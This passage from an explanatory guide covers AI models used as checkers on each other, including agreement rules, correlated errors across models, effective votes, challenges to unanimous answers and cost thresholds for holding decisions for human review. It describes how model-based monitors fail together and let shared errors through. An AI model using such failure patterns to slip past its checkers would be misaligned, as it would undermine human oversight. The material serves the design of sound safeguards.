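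The best rule depends on how much a wrong payment costs compared with a false hold. At $50 per false hold, requiring two of the three checkers to object is the best choice for ordinary payments, where an error costs $5,000. Letting any one checker hold a payment is cheaper than requiring two only if an error costs more than about $206,000, so the company could use that rule for its largest transfers or for irreversible actions, such as deleting a database. Requiring all three to object makes sense only if an error costs less than about $110.

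Researchers face a similar choice when they use models to find papers for a review. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) describes earlier work by Thode and colleagues, who included a paper if any of their models selected it. This rule found more relevant papers but let in more irrelevant ones. It suits a first pass, since a person can discard an irrelevant paper later but may never learn about one that the models left out.

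When the checkers are repeated runs of one model, the operator has a wider choice of agreement rules. *IRIS* (2026) tests an AI agent that simulates structural changes in materials, using 53 cases with ten runs each and models including GPT-6 Astra. The agent applies a fix only if enough runs choose it. Otherwise it stops and defers to a person. For every threshold from one run to ten, the study plots the share of cases resolved without a person against the share that received a harmful fix. An operator can use such a plot to choose a threshold, provided the test cases resemble the real work.

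### Handling disagreement

When the models disagree, the system usually holds the decision for a person to review. But the models may disagree because the case is ambiguous, and the person may find it difficult too. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with people who had labelled the same texts. In the studies where the human labels were more reliable, the models agreed with a human labeller about 89% of the time on clear texts and 66% on ambiguous ones. The models also disagreed with one another much more on texts that divided people. In such cases, more information or a clearer rule may help more than another vote.

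The models' reasons can show what kind of help a case needs. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) proposes rules for content moderation that compare the models' decisions and their reasons. If both match, the system can decide automatically. If the models interpret the case differently, the system usually looks for more context before it asks a person. High-risk cases go to a person even when the models agree.

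An agreement check can give a human reviewer a shortlist. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) describes a system that keeps every option that is plausible enough based on the models' combined outputs. If one option remains, the system acts on it. If several remain, a person chooses among them. If none remain, a person reviews the whole case. For a payment with two possible account numbers, a clerk could see both numbers and the documents they came from. This saves time, but it could also lead the clerk to overlook a third number that is correct.

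Some systems act cautiously at once and leave the review for later. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) describes a triage system in which two agents rate the severity of each case. When they disagree, the system overrides the result in the cautious direction. This rule prevented 92.8% of the underratings that disagreements would have caused. The system also flags a case if both agents rate it as normal but are unsure, since a check that responds only to disagreement would release it.

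The same system ranks cases so that people see the most worrying ones first. In one part of the data, 411 of 448 dangerous underratings were among the 15% of cases that people had time to review. The other 37 would have stayed in the queue, so when people can't review every case, the system also needs a safe default for the rest.

### Delay, computing and staff time

If the checkers run at the same time, an automatic decision takes as long as the slowest one. In Vivekanantha and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2 took 27 minutes to process the eight papers and Gemini 3 Pro took 36. Running them together would take 36 minutes, instead of 63 one after the other. A check that needs a person can take much longer. Kota notes that UMA, a service that settles disputed prediction markets by a vote, takes 48 to 96 hours.

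The two models cost $3.22 for all eight papers. For payments, suppose each of three checkers reads 3,000 tokens of documents and writes 300. At the prices Vivekanantha and colleagues recorded for GPT-5.2, checking 100,000 payments a day would cost about $2,800. If each checker reasoned at length and wrote 3,000 tokens, the daily cost would rise to about $14,000. Both figures are far below the $500,000 a day the company loses to wrong payments without a safeguard.

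Staff time can matter more. If staff spend 30 seconds reviewing each held payment, requiring two objections to hold a payment creates about an hour of work a day, while letting a single checker hold one creates nearly 26 hours. At the coverage of Kota's strictest rule, the company would hold 52,600 payments a day, which would take 438 hours to review.

Thirty seconds is probably too little for these cases, because payments that cause disagreement tend to be harder to review than the average one. A clerk may have to call the supplier or find an old contract. At five minutes each, even the 129 payments held under the two-objection rule would take almost 11 hours a day.

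## Why models that agree can all be wrong

If any one of the payment company's three checkers can hold a payment, and their errors are independent, only one wrong payment in 8,000 gets through. The case for trusting agreement depends on each checker usually being right and on one checker's mistake not making another's more likely. If a question has several possible wrong answers, it also depends on checkers that err seldom choosing the same one. If these conditions hold, models that agree are almost certainly right.

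The first premise is easy to test and often true. The second usually fails, and a small failure is enough to do great damage. Suppose the checkers share a tenth of their misses, perhaps because they all read the same outdated contract. Each still misses 5% of wrong payments, but 0.5% of wrong payments now get past all three for a common reason. The other 4.5% remain independent:

*missed by all three = 0.005 + 0.045³ = 0.51%*

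This is about forty times the 0.0125% for independent checkers. The company would release a wrong payment every two days instead of every 80 days. A fourth checker with the same weakness would only reduce the figure to 0.50%. The rule that requires two objections is affected much less. Its misses would rise from 0.725% to 1.09%, because it already released many payments that two checkers had missed by chance. Testing the checkers one at a time would not reveal this, since each would still miss 5%.

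Errors can also coincide when the checkers share no source. Suppose nine in ten wrong payments are easy to spot, and each checker misses 1% of these. The rest are hard, and each checker misses 41% of them. Each checker's overall miss rate is still 5%, and the checkers decide separately on every payment. But all three checkers miss the same 0.69% of wrong payments, almost all of them hard ones.

Eckhardt and Lee made this argument about software in 1985. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, also describes a later refinement, that programs could fail together less often than they would by chance if their developers find different cases hard. In his example from a nuclear safety project, a fault in one program could only turn a correct 0 into a 1, and a fault in the other could only turn a correct 1 into a 0, so the two faults could never cause errors on the same input.

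### One program written 27 times

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs every version and takes the majority's output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Without communicating with one another, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides, from a set of radar points, whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs.

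The programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Critics objected that professionals might have done better than students. Bishop urges caution for a different reason. He argues that the task itself makes failures coincide, because the launch program combines many conditions with "or", so a mistake in one condition affects the output only when all the others are false.

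Suppose that happens on one input in ten, and two programs each miscalculate one condition on 1% of inputs, independently of each other. Each program then visibly fails on 0.1% of inputs. They fail together on 0.001%, ten times what you would get by multiplying their failure rates. Bishop thinks the launch program may be close to a worst case for this effect.

Correlated errors also appeared in tasks with little of this masking. In a NASA experiment with 20 programs for inertial guidance, voting groups of three failed only about four times less often than single programs, mainly because several teams had misunderstood the specification or the problem. In a later flight-control experiment with a clearer specification and more thorough testing, such groups failed about 13 times less often than single programs. Removing shared misunderstandings before programming starts can therefore help more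 than adding another program.

### The same program written by AI agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with five coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The agents ran 23 models between them and wrote in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 combinations of agent, model and language, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests.

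Most of these programs were very reliable, and 27 never failed on a million inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many programs failed on exactly the same inputs even though different agents wrote them in different languages.

Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometry mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method finds the smallest circle that contains all three points. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the limit is 6, these programs wrongly report that the points don't fit.

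The acceptance tests were unlikely to catch such a rare failure, because a program that fails on 419 of a million inputs has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests. A test written for three points nearly in a line would have exposed the mistake.

Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 across all 17,296 possible groups of three. About 68% of the groups never failed. Ron and colleagues call these results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

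A single unreliable program explains most of this improvement. It failed 10,469 times, which accounts for 218 of the average of 387 failures per program, and the other two members of a group almost always outvoted it. Voting helped much less with the geometric mistake that several programs shared, probably because two programs with that mistake can outvote the third. The worst groups failed 419 times, and judging by the averages, nearly every group that failed at all failed about that often.

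Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and 12 models. Combining five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. That gain was 44% of what independent failures would have allowed, and the share fell below 30% when all the programs came from one model. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the instructions.

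### Choosing the same wrong answer

If programs fail on the same input but produce different outputs, an agreement check will hold the case. It misses the error when they give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both err choose the same wrong answer, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

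Random choice is a weak baseline, because people who write exams choose wrong options that look plausible, and even unrelated test-takers would often pick the same one. Kim and colleagues' figures therefore don't prove that the models share a hidden defect. The reason hardly matters for an agreement check, because a wrong answer that every checker picks will get through.

Models shared more errors if they came from the same company or used the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. One possible reason is that accurate models mostly miss the hardest questions and those whose official answer is wrong. Kim and colleagues suggest that newer models may be converging despite their apparent differences.

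A company that buys two checkers with different brand names could also be paying for nearly the same model twice. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

Checkers can wrongly halt the same decisions as well as miss the same errors. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each picked a language model at random to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if each employer had chosen whom to interview at random. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, but a good applicant whom one model underrates is likely to do badly with the others too.

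Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, show how shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate. They gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Questions that only one or two models missed may inflate this figure, because so few models had to agree. The majority was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

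Manrique and colleagues conclude that reliability has to come from better models or authoritative sources rather than consensus. Their data support this for voting, but accepting only unanimous answers and sending the other questions to a person would have done better. All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on only five. Even if they had all chosen the same wrong option on those five, 95% of the unanimous answers would have been right. However, at least 205 of the 305 questions would have gone to a person.

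Several of the hardest questions depended on a document that the models didn't have or on a very recent court ruling, so a larger panel would not have helped.

### Counting effective votes

Statisticians have a simple way to express how much correlated errors reduce the value of a panel. Suppose *k* judges are about equally accurate, and every pair has the same error correlation *r*. The correlation is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always err together. The average of their votes then varies as much as the average of *n* independent votes, where:

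*n = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)*

This number *n* is the panel's effective votes. When *r* is 0, *n* equals *k*, and when *r* is 1, *n* equals 1 for any number of judges. As the panel grows, *n* approaches 1/*r*, so a panel of any size whose judges have a correlation of 0.5 provides at most two effective votes.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority answer from 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation could never raise the number above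 2.6.

The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. On this task and three others, more sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of this gap, except for one unstable method that helped on one task and hurt on another.

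A panel of models often beats its average member but not its best. A company can only identify the best member if it has reliable answers to test against, so a vote can still protect the company from choosing a bad model by mistake.

Releasing only the unanimous verdicts of the same nine judges would have held back most of the errors that a majority vote made. The judges were unanimous on 319 pairs, and 90.9% of those verdicts were right. When at least one judge disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. The majority made 280 errors in all, and the unanimity rule would have released 29 of them. It would have held back the other 681 pairs, including 430 that the majority had got right and 22 on which all nine judges were wrong but split between the two wrong answers.

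A 9% error rate is still far higher than the 0.02% expected from nine unanimous judges if their errors were independent. It is close to the error rate of about 10% expected when two independent judges with the panel's average accuracy agree, assuming they choose evenly between the wrong answers. The match is partly luck, because the formula describes how much an average varies, not how reliable a unanimous verdict is.

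Ambiguous sentences, on which people also disagreed, may explain some of the shared errors. But the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the full panel's effective votes to 1.94, so it did not make them more independent.

### Stronger models and more diverse panels

Kohli's judges are no longer the best available. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, along with weaker models that anyone can download. Each judge had to choose the better of two responses. The table gives the results for three panels on the same 400 pairs.

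| Panel | Judges | Average judge right | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Five downloadable and six leading models | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The three leading models erred together 7.7 times as often as independence predicts. The correlation has a simple practical meaning. If two judges each err with probability *p*, then once one has erred, the chance that the other has too is:

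*p + r × (1 − p)*

For these models, the chance that the second judge is wrong when the first is wrong is 0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92, or about 60%. If their errors were independent, it would be 8%. A second leading model would therefore catch only about 40% of the first one's errors.

The mixed panel had the most effective votes, but the three leading models voting alone were slightly more accurate. On a second set of 300 pairs, about the safety of responses, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%. Having many effective votes is therefore not enough to make a panel good, because judges can be independent and still be inaccurate.

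An agreement check involves the same trade-off. The average error correlation between a leading model and a weaker one was only 0.07. With the error rates in the table, this implies that checking a leading model against a weaker one would flag about 55% of the leading model's errors but also 33% of its right answers. Checking it against a second leading model would flag only 3.5% of the right answers. The company might therefore use the weaker model to check its largest transfers and the second leading model to check the rest.

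The number of effective votes can also overstate a group's reliability if its judges share a weakness that affects only some cases. In an artificial test by Hossain and colleagues, the consensus became less reliable as they added cases on which judges with the same bias failed together. Yet the overall correlation fell, and the measured number of effective votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0. An average over all cases can hide the few on which the judges fail together, so it makes sense to measure the correlation separately for the most dangerous kinds of error.

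### Sensors that agree

Physical sensors can also agree and all be wrong. On 5 November 2014, Lufthansa flight 1829 was climbing out of Bilbao when two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze. These vanes measure the angle at which air meets the wings. The aircraft's computers use this angle to prevent a stall, in which the wings lose lift.

The two frozen vanes had stuck at similar angles, so their readings agreed, and the Airbus A321's computers rejected the third sensor, the only one still working. At first this did no harm. But the angle at which the automatic stall protection intervenes becomes smaller as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound. Once that angle fell below the frozen readings, the computers pushed the nose down, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet. The pilots stopped the descent, later restored normal control by switching off part of the system that supplied air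 data to the computers, and landed safely.

A two-out-of-three vote among three sensors protects against one sensor failing by itself, but not against ice, which can disable identical sensors on the same aircraft at the same time. Two frozen sensor vanes agree much more closely than two working ones might in rough air, so a check that looks only for disagreement won't flag them. A simple test for a reading that stays constant while the aircraft manoeuvres could have exposed the fault.

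A Soviet false alarm on 26 September 1983 shows the value of a different kind of sensor. Early-warning satellites detected what looked like one American missile launch, and then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and reported a malfunction. He doubted that an American attack would begin with only five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new satellite system. Ground radar did not confirm the launches in the minutes that followed. The satellites had most likely registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket exhaust.

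Satellites and radar have few causes of error in common. The satellites were built to detect the light of a rocket's exhaust, while radar detects radio waves that bounce off the missile, so sunlight on a cloud can't trigger both. A second satellite of the same design, at a similar angle, might have confirmed the false alarm.

Waiting for the second opinion took time, because ground radar can't detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. For the first few minutes, radar would have shown nothing even in a real attack. A system that waits for a different kind of evidence has less time to respond, and its designers need to know how long it must wait before a missing signal counts as evidence. Petrov also made his judgement before that evidence was complete, so the case doesn't clearly show that an automatic rule would have worked.

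### Making checkers more independent

The easiest way to seek independence is to use models from different companies. Nogueira and colleagues found that this works better than asking one model repeatedly for code, but it often helps less than one might hope. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the number of effective votes fell from 2.18 to 1.93, because the best judges tended to miss the same items. Each of the three most correlated pairs in the full panel combined judges from different companies. Among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested on the 400 pairs, the average correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 among three models from Google.

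Adding people may provide more independence than adding another model. Kohli estimates that ten people labelling the sentences would carry about 5.8 effective votes. That figure may be too high, because the estimate treats the people as interchangeable and measures their errors against the majority opinion of people like them.

Giving the checkers different evidence, such as the supplier's contract and the receiving bank's records, addresses the cause of many shared errors more directly. If this cut the shared part of their misses from a tenth to a hundredth, 0.06% of wrong payments would get past all three checkers instead of 0.51%, a much larger improvement than a fourth checker could offer.

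The sources that checkers rely on have to originate separately. If a fraudster e-mails a new account number and a clerk copies it into both the contract file and the supplier database, two checkers who consult these records will both confirm the fraudulent account number. A phone call to a number the company already had on file would provide an independent check. Shared instructions can also cause shared errors, because every checker can correctly follow a wrong rule. In the nuclear safety project, three teams in different countries built the same system. When Bishop and his colleagues compared the programs, every fault they found came from an omission or ambiguity in the common specification.

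Bishop describes how nuclear plants carry the idea further by using safeguards that work in physically different ways. Control rods and water with boron in it can each stop a reaction, and a concrete shell contains radioactive material if both fail. The payment company's nearest equivalent would be the separate account that holds only enough money for an hour of payments. That limit works even if every checker approves the same wrong payments, because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising that they're wrong.

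### Challenging a unanimous answer

A system can also test an agreement by looking for reasons to doubt it. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, tried this on medical exam questions, sampling eight answers to each from a single small model, Qwen3-8B (8 billion parameters). On MedQA, a set of questions styled after medical licensing exams, all eight answers agreed from the start on 746 questions, and 100 of these unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a harder set for experts, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

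Unanimity here means that one model gave the same answer eight times, which is weaker evidence than eight models agreeing. Larger models would probably make fewer errors.

For each unanimous answer, the system asked the model to write search queries for evidence that might support a different answer or contradict the agreed one, then used those queries to retrieve medical documents. The model then answered the question eight more times, given the documents and an instruction to play devil's advocate. Wang and colleagues counted the consensus as overturned if the majority no longer chose the original answer.

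Across three sets of questions, the challenge overturned 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. At these rates, the challenge would catch 14 to 27 of the 100 wrong answers on the 746 questions above and put 21 to 36 right ones on hold. At least 73 wrong answers would still pass, so an answer that passes the challenge is only slightly more trustworthy than before.

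Most of the effect came from the opposing documents, so telling a model to be more critical can't replace giving it new evidence. With the instruction to play devil's advocate but no documents, the model never changed its majority answer. Irrelevant documents overturned 1.0% of the wrong answers. When Wang and colleagues kept the opposing documents but used a neutral instruction, the challenge still overturned 12.0% of wrong answers and 3.6% of right ones.

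The results also depended on how readily a model changed its answers when challenged. Llama-3.1-8B changed 54.2% of its wrong unanimous answers in one test, but on some questions it changed up to 28.3% of the right ones. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a model trained for medical reasoning, was wrong on only 6.2% of its unanimous MedQA answers, and it changed 15.4% of those when challenged.

Wang and colleagues also compared the reasons behind the eight identical answers, because they expected a sound answer to have a consistent explanation. Combined with the challenge, this comparison let the system release 55% of the unanimous MedQA answers with an error rate of 9.0%, down from 13.4%. A hospital would want a much lower rate, and it is unclear whether the method works as well outside multiple-choice questions.

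The challenge took a median of 114 seconds per question, on top of 72 seconds to produce the original answers. The payment company couldn't spend that long on every payment, but it could challenge the few that are large and irreversible, using records from outside its own database.

### Stopping on disagreement

Shared errors do less damage if a disagreement stops the action instead of being settled by a vote. Bishop compares three versions of a program that vote with two versions that trigger a safe shutdown whenever they differ. Suppose each version has a 10% chance of being faulty, and all faulty versions share the same fault. The voting group is unsafe if at least two versions are faulty, which has a 2.8% chance of happening. The pair is unsafe only if both versions are faulty, which has a 1% chance.

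The pair achieves this with one version fewer, but it shuts down whenever one of them fails. This suits a nuclear reactor or a payment queue, where a halt is usually safe. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its designers have a stronger reason to use voting, which keeps the system running. Even there, if the versions seriously disagree, the computers could give up some of their authority and warn the pilots.

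### Measuring the shared errors

An operator can estimate how many errors its checkers share by giving them all the same cases with known answers and recording which cases each one misses, along with its accuracy. Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small trusted sample for this, and used about 100 examples in some of their tests. A sample that size is enough to reveal strong correlation between checkers that err often, but not to find rare failures of accurate ones.

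If 0.5% of wrong payments get past all three of the payment company's checkers, a sample of 100 wrong payments will probably include none of them. The company would need a sample of about 600 for a 95% chance of including at least one. It could create wrong payments by altering account numbers and amounts in old ones, though these artificial errors may be easier to catch than those staff and fraudsters produce. The artificial errors would also leave out any cause of shared failure the company hadn't thought of, so it should add every real wrong payment it later discovers to the sample.

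The correct answers used to check models need to come from people or outside records. In Kim and colleagues' tests, a model that graded other models' answers scored the less accurate ones too highly, because it graded the mistakes it shared with them as correct. If the company uses a fourth model to audit the payments the first three approved, the audit could report almost no errors for the same reason.

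## Weighing false halts against missed errors

A stricter safeguard usually misses fewer errors but stops more good decisions. To choose how strict to be, an operator has to put both kinds of mistake in the same units, usually money. Chow (1957) did this for machines that read printed characters, by assigning a weight to each error, each rejected character and each correct reading. The same reasoning applies to an AI system that can either act or hold a decision for a person.

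### The cost rule

Suppose a decision has a probability *p* of being wrong. Holding a right decision costs *C*, and holding a wrong one averts a loss of *L*. On average a hold saves *p × L* and costs *(1 − p) × C*, so it is worthwhile when:

*p > C ÷ (C + L)*

In the payment example, *C* is $50 and *L* is $5,000, so the threshold is 50 ÷ 5,050, or about 1%. Releasing a payment with a 2% chance of being wrong loses $100 on average, while holding it costs $49, so holding it is better even though the payment is almost certainly fine.

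*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives a slightly different form of Chow's rule, in which a decision is held when its expected loss exceeds the loss from holding it. This version counts a loss for every hold, even one that catches an error, and puts the threshold at exactly 1%. The two versions differ noticeably only when the loss from an error is little more than the loss from a hold.

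*L* is the loss that a hold prevents, which can be less than the cost of the error. If the clerks who review held payments recognise only 80% of the wrong ones, *L* falls to $4,000 and the threshold rises to 1.2%.

The threshold should also vary with the amount at stake. If a wrong payment loses its full value, the company should hold a $200 payment only when it is more than 20% likely to be wrong, but a $200,000 payment when the chance exceeds one in 4,000. *Cost-sensitive learning to optimize business metrics*, a tutorial from the software company Probabl, describes the same choice in card fraud. The system has to accept or reject each transaction before anyone knows whether it is fraudulent, and it aims to maximise the gain or minimise the cost.

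### Rare errors

Holding the payments that the company's detector flags is worthwhile even though only 8.7% of them are wrong, because that share is almost nine times the 1% threshold. Holding them averts $475,000 a day in losses and costs about $50,000. It would save money until the detector flagged about 9.5% of correct payments instead of 1%. Clerks would then be checking roughly 9,500 false halts a day to find 95 errors.

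Axelsson (1999) argues in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for a computer intrusion detection system, because intrusions are so rare. How much this matters depends on the costs and on how rare the errors are. If the company improves its supplier records and cuts wrong payments from 100 a day to 10, the same detector will catch 9.5 of them on average and still flag about 1,000 correct payments. It will avert $47,500 in losses a day at a cost of $50,000, so the company would do slightly better to switch it off, even though the detector was well worth having before the records improved.

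The company may be able to hold only some of the flagged payments, rather than all or none. Suppose the detector also gives each payment a risk score, and the 600 flagged payments with the lowest scores include only 3 wrong ones. Each of those 600 then has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, which is below the threshold. Holding them costs $29,850 and prevents $15,000 in losses, so the company should release them and hold the other 494. The average for all flagged payments doesn't show this because the riskier payments raise it.

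### Halting everything

A single hold affects one payment, but halting the whole system for an hour holds about 4,167 payments and costs about $208,000. On an ordinary day, this prevents almost no errors, because the four or so wrong payments in the queue go out with the rest when the halt ends.

As with the crashed monitor, a halt is worthwhile if there is more than a 10% chance that a fault like the bad database update is under way. The threshold for holding a single payment is only 1%.

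The evidence required differs much more than these thresholds suggest, because system-wide faults are rarer than wrong payments. The likelihood ratio, whose logarithm CUSUM adds up, measures how strongly evidence points to a problem. Multiplying the prior odds of a problem by this ratio gives the odds after the evidence.

One payment in 1,000 is wrong, so the odds that a given payment is wrong start at 1 to 999. To reach the 1% threshold, the company needs evidence that is about 10 times as likely for a wrong payment as for a right one. The detector flags 95% of wrong payments and 1% of right ones, a ratio of 95, so one flag is enough. For the whole system, suppose a fault like the bad update happens once a year and would last an hour. The chance that one is under way in any given hour is 1 in 8,760, and raising it to 10% takes evidence that is about 970 times as likely during the fault as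 on an ordinary day. A single flag is only about 9.5 times as likely, so a breaker has to add up evidence over many payments, as CUSUM does.

On the same figures, each false halt costs about $417,000 if staff need two hours to establish that the alarm was false. Setting the CUSUM limit to give one false alarm a year instead of one a month saves about $4.6 million a year and adds only $6,000 to the loss from each real fault of the size in the earlier table.

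*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* considers a similar problem for computer networks. Acting on every signal is costly when intruders are rare, but ignoring signals makes the detector useless, so the paper proposes policies based on waiting. Suppose one user in 1,000 is an intruder, and the detector is as accurate as the one for payments. A user with one flag has an 8.7% chance of being an intruder, and a user with two independent flags has a 90% chance. Waiting for the second flag gives an intruder more time to do damage, and the second flag may add little evidence if an honest user's odd working hours cause both.

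### Wrong costs and wrong probabilities

The company probably knows the cost of a wrong payment better than the cost of a false hold. A supplier paid a day late might not notice, or might stop deliveries. If a false hold costs $500 instead of $50, the threshold rises to 9.1% and holding every flagged payment loses the company about $25,000 a day. Holding them all stops being worthwhile once a false hold costs more than about $475, so the company should find out whether its actual cost is close to that.

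The company could also easily count the same money twice. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* warns against setting out costs in a way that makes no economic sense. Crediting each successful hold with $5,000 saved and also charging each wrong release with $5,000 lost would be this kind of mistake, and it would double *L* and halve the threshold.

The rule also assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that among payments the model rates as 1% likely to be wrong, about 1% are. But as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, Chow's rule doesn't need the exact probability, only which side of the threshold it falls on. If a model estimates a 0.05% chance of error when the true chance is 0.5%, the difference doesn't matter, because the company should release the payment in either case.

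An error in the estimated probability can be expensive if it puts a payment on the wrong side of the threshold. Suppose the model estimates that payments to new suppliers have a 0.5% chance of being wrong, when the true figure is 2%. With 1,000 such payments a day, releasing them loses $100,000 a day, while holding them would cost $49,000. The company would also need a fair amount of data to notice the error, because a sample of 200 payments would contain about four wrong ones instead of the expected one.

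When probabilities contain errors of this kind, a single threshold is no longer the best choice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes a separate threshold for each class of case. The company could hold payments to new suppliers at a lower stated risk than payments to old ones. Such local thresholds take more data and computing to set, according to *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of systems that can decline to answer.

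Hendrickx and colleagues also distinguish ambiguous cases from cases unlike anything in the training data. A model's uncertainty can often identify ambiguous cases, but the model may be confidently wrong about unfamiliar ones. The company should therefore hold a payment in a currency it has never used, even if the model estimates only a tiny chance of error.

### Harms without a price

For some actions, the threshold is too low to apply in practice. Suppose a wrong database deletion would cost a company $20 million, and asking an engineer to confirm a deletion costs $50. The company should then hold any deletion with more than about a one in 400,000 chance of being wrong, but nobody can estimate a probability that small from experience. The company can instead have an engineer confirm every deletion. If its agents make 40 deletions a day, this costs $2,000 a day, which is worthwhile if it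 prevents at least one wrong deletion every 27 years.

Making an action reversible reduces *L* instead. If a 48-hour delay like Railway's cut the cost of fixing a wrong deletion to $2,000, the threshold would rise to 2.4% and most deletions could go ahead without an engineer.

The cost rule works with averages, which suit a company that makes thousands of small payments. It treats a one in 10,000 chance of losing $50 million as equal to a certain loss of $5,000. A company with $20 million in reserve would survive losing $5,000 but not $50 million, so it has reason to pay much more than $5,000 to avoid the risk. The savings and losses can also fall on different people. A hospital that releases more automatic diagnoses saves money, but its patients suffer the missed errors.

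Franc and colleagues note that the loss from a hold is hard to state when it is measured in different units from the loss from an error, such as a doctor's time and a patient's health. An operator can then set the highest acceptable error rate and release as many decisions as possible, or set the share to release and minimize the error rate. Franc and colleagues prove that both lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's. The system releases decisions whose expected loss is below a threshold, holds those above it, and may choose at random for those exactly on it.

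Choosing a threshold for review sets a trade-off between errors and unnecessary reviews, whether or not anyone puts a price on an error. If a hospital holds for review every diagnosis with more than a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and each review takes a doctor ten minutes, it is treating one error as equal to 999 unnecessary reviews, or about 167 hours of a doctor's time. Doctors and patients can discuss whether that is too much or too little, even if they would refuse to put a dollar value on a missed cancer.

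In other systems, a hold has no clear price, but people can review only so many. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) studies this case. If the payment company's clerks can review 600 payments a day, it should hold the 600 with the highest expected losses. Suppose the 600th has a 3% chance of being wrong. Holding one more like it would save about $100 on average, so the company should hire another clerk.

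### When halting does harm

In intensive care, stopping a machine can be as dangerous as letting it make a mistake. Suppose a computer adjusts the dose of a drug that keeps a patient's blood pressure up. A breaker that simply stops the pump could endanger the patient within minutes, whether or not the computer had made an error.

Suppose a faulty pump controller does 10 units of harm if it keeps running, and stopping the drug does 2 units whether or not there is a fault. Stopping then does less expected harm than continuing if the chance of a fault exceeds 20%. If the breaker instead switches the pump to a fixed dose that a doctor chose in advance and calls a nurse, and this does only 0.2 units of harm, the threshold falls to 2%. A better safe state therefore lets the hospital intervene on much weaker evidence, which may help patients more than a more accurate detector would.

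### Choosing a threshold from past cases

An operator can test each possible threshold on past cases with known outcomes. The operator sorts the cases by the system's confidence, from highest to lowest, then calculates the coverage (the share of cases released) and the error rate among released cases at each threshold. Plotting one against the other shows how many decisions the system must hold to reach a given error rate.

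A better measure of confidence lowers the error rate at every level of coverage, the share of answers released. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested whether a model could judge its own answers to school science questions. Qwen-7B, a small open model, released the 80% of its answers with the highest confidence scores. The error rate was 36.9% when the score was based on the average likelihood of the answer's words, and 27.1% when the model checked its own work. With the error rate capped at 10%, self-checking raised coverage from 0.9% to 46.3%. The gain was smaller on questions about common misconceptions, where the error rate at 80% coverage fell from 44.4% to 39.5%.

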